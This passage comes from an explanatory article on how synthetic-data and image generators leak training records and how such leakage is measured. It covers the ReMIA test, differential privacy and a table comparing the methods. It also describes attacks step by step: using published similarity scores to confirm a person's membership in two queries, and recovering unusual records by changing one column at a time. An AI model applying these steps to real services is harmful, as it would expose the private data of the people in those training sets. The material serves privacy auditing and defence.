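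Only one record in the dataset gave "Holland-Netherlands" as the person's native country. Of the models trained on that record, 92% produced the value somewhere in their output, while models trained without it never did. Anyone who saw the value could therefore conclude that this person's record was in the training data. The distance test missed this because it gives every column the same weight, and the generated rows with that value were otherwise quite unlike the original and were not even its nearest neighbours.

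An image generator could leak in the same way if one training photograph showed a unique badge and the badge later appeared on invented people. Image models may leak more or less often than these table generators, since an encoder compares pictures very differently from a column-by-column distance.

Attacks that train hundreds of models are too expensive for most developers. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) proposes a test that trains the generator only twice, on two partly overlapping datasets. The test trains a classifier to distinguish the two models' outputs, then checks whether it can also identify which dataset an original record came from. If it can, the outputs carry information about particular records. In the paper's experiments, also on tables, the test was about as sensitive as the attacks that train hundreds of models. All three researchers work for Aindo, which sells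 synthetic data, and they included Aindo's generator in the evaluation.

### When the similarity score is itself the leak

A similarity test uses the training data, so publishing its results can reveal what the data contain. Ganev and De Cristofaro studied companies whose customers can generate synthetic data and see the similarity scores. One of these scores is the share of generated records that exactly match a training record.

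To test whether a person's record was in the training data, an attacker generates a dataset, notes the share of matches, then adds the record and requests the share again. If the number of matches rises, the record was in the training data. The attack needed two requests and less than a second, and it was right every time against all five generators tested. Three established membership attacks on the same generators took hours and had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95.

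An attacker can also use the scores to recover training records they don't have. They submit one generated record with 100 copies of another whose distance they know, and work out the first record's distance from the summary figures. They then change one column at a time, keeping the changes that bring the record closer, until the distance reaches zero. Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered between 78% and 100% of the unusual training records this way. One of their datasets consisted of handwritten digits, treated as rows of numbers.

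The same could happen with photographs. If a hospital let people upload a scan and see its highest similarity to the training set, anyone with a patient's scan could learn from a result of 1 that the patient was in the study. Rounding the scores or reporting only a pass or fail would reveal less, but Ganev and De Cristofaro show that even filtering can leak information. When they removed every generated point too close to a training point in a simple two-dimensional dataset, holes in the output showed where the outliers were. Chen and colleagues' method of steering generated images away from their nearest training image could leave similar holes. In data with many dimensions, though, an attacker would probably have to know already which image to look for.

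The formal alternative is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that including or excluding one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. It would also cap the leave-out score at ε. But the guarantee covers only the model, so if a company also publishes exact similarity scores computed from the original data, those scores leak information about that data as before.

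### What each method needs

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Access to the model | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour similarity | Does this generated image match a training image? | Generated and training images | None | None |
| Leave-out score | How much does the model's probability for this image depend on having trained on it? | The full training set | Full, including probabilities | About 100 runs |
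| SolidMark | Can the model recall a random detail attached to this image? | Bordered training images and their keys | Ability to fill in part of an image | One run with the borders in place |
| Membership inference with comparison models | Did the model train on this image? | The image and a large set of similar ones | Its error on the image | 16 or more runs |
| Membership inference from caption changes | Did the model train on this image? | The image and its caption | Noise predictions, or only generated images | None |
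| Two-model comparison | Does this kind of generator reveal which data it used? | The training set, split in two | Generated data from both models | Two runs |

Outsiders can rarely use the stronger methods. For a closed image service with an undisclosed training set, they can compare its output with pictures they already suspect it copied, or run a black-box membership test, which does only slightly better than guessing on web-scale data. Developers have more options, but some require preparation before training, such as adding borders to images or holding images out.
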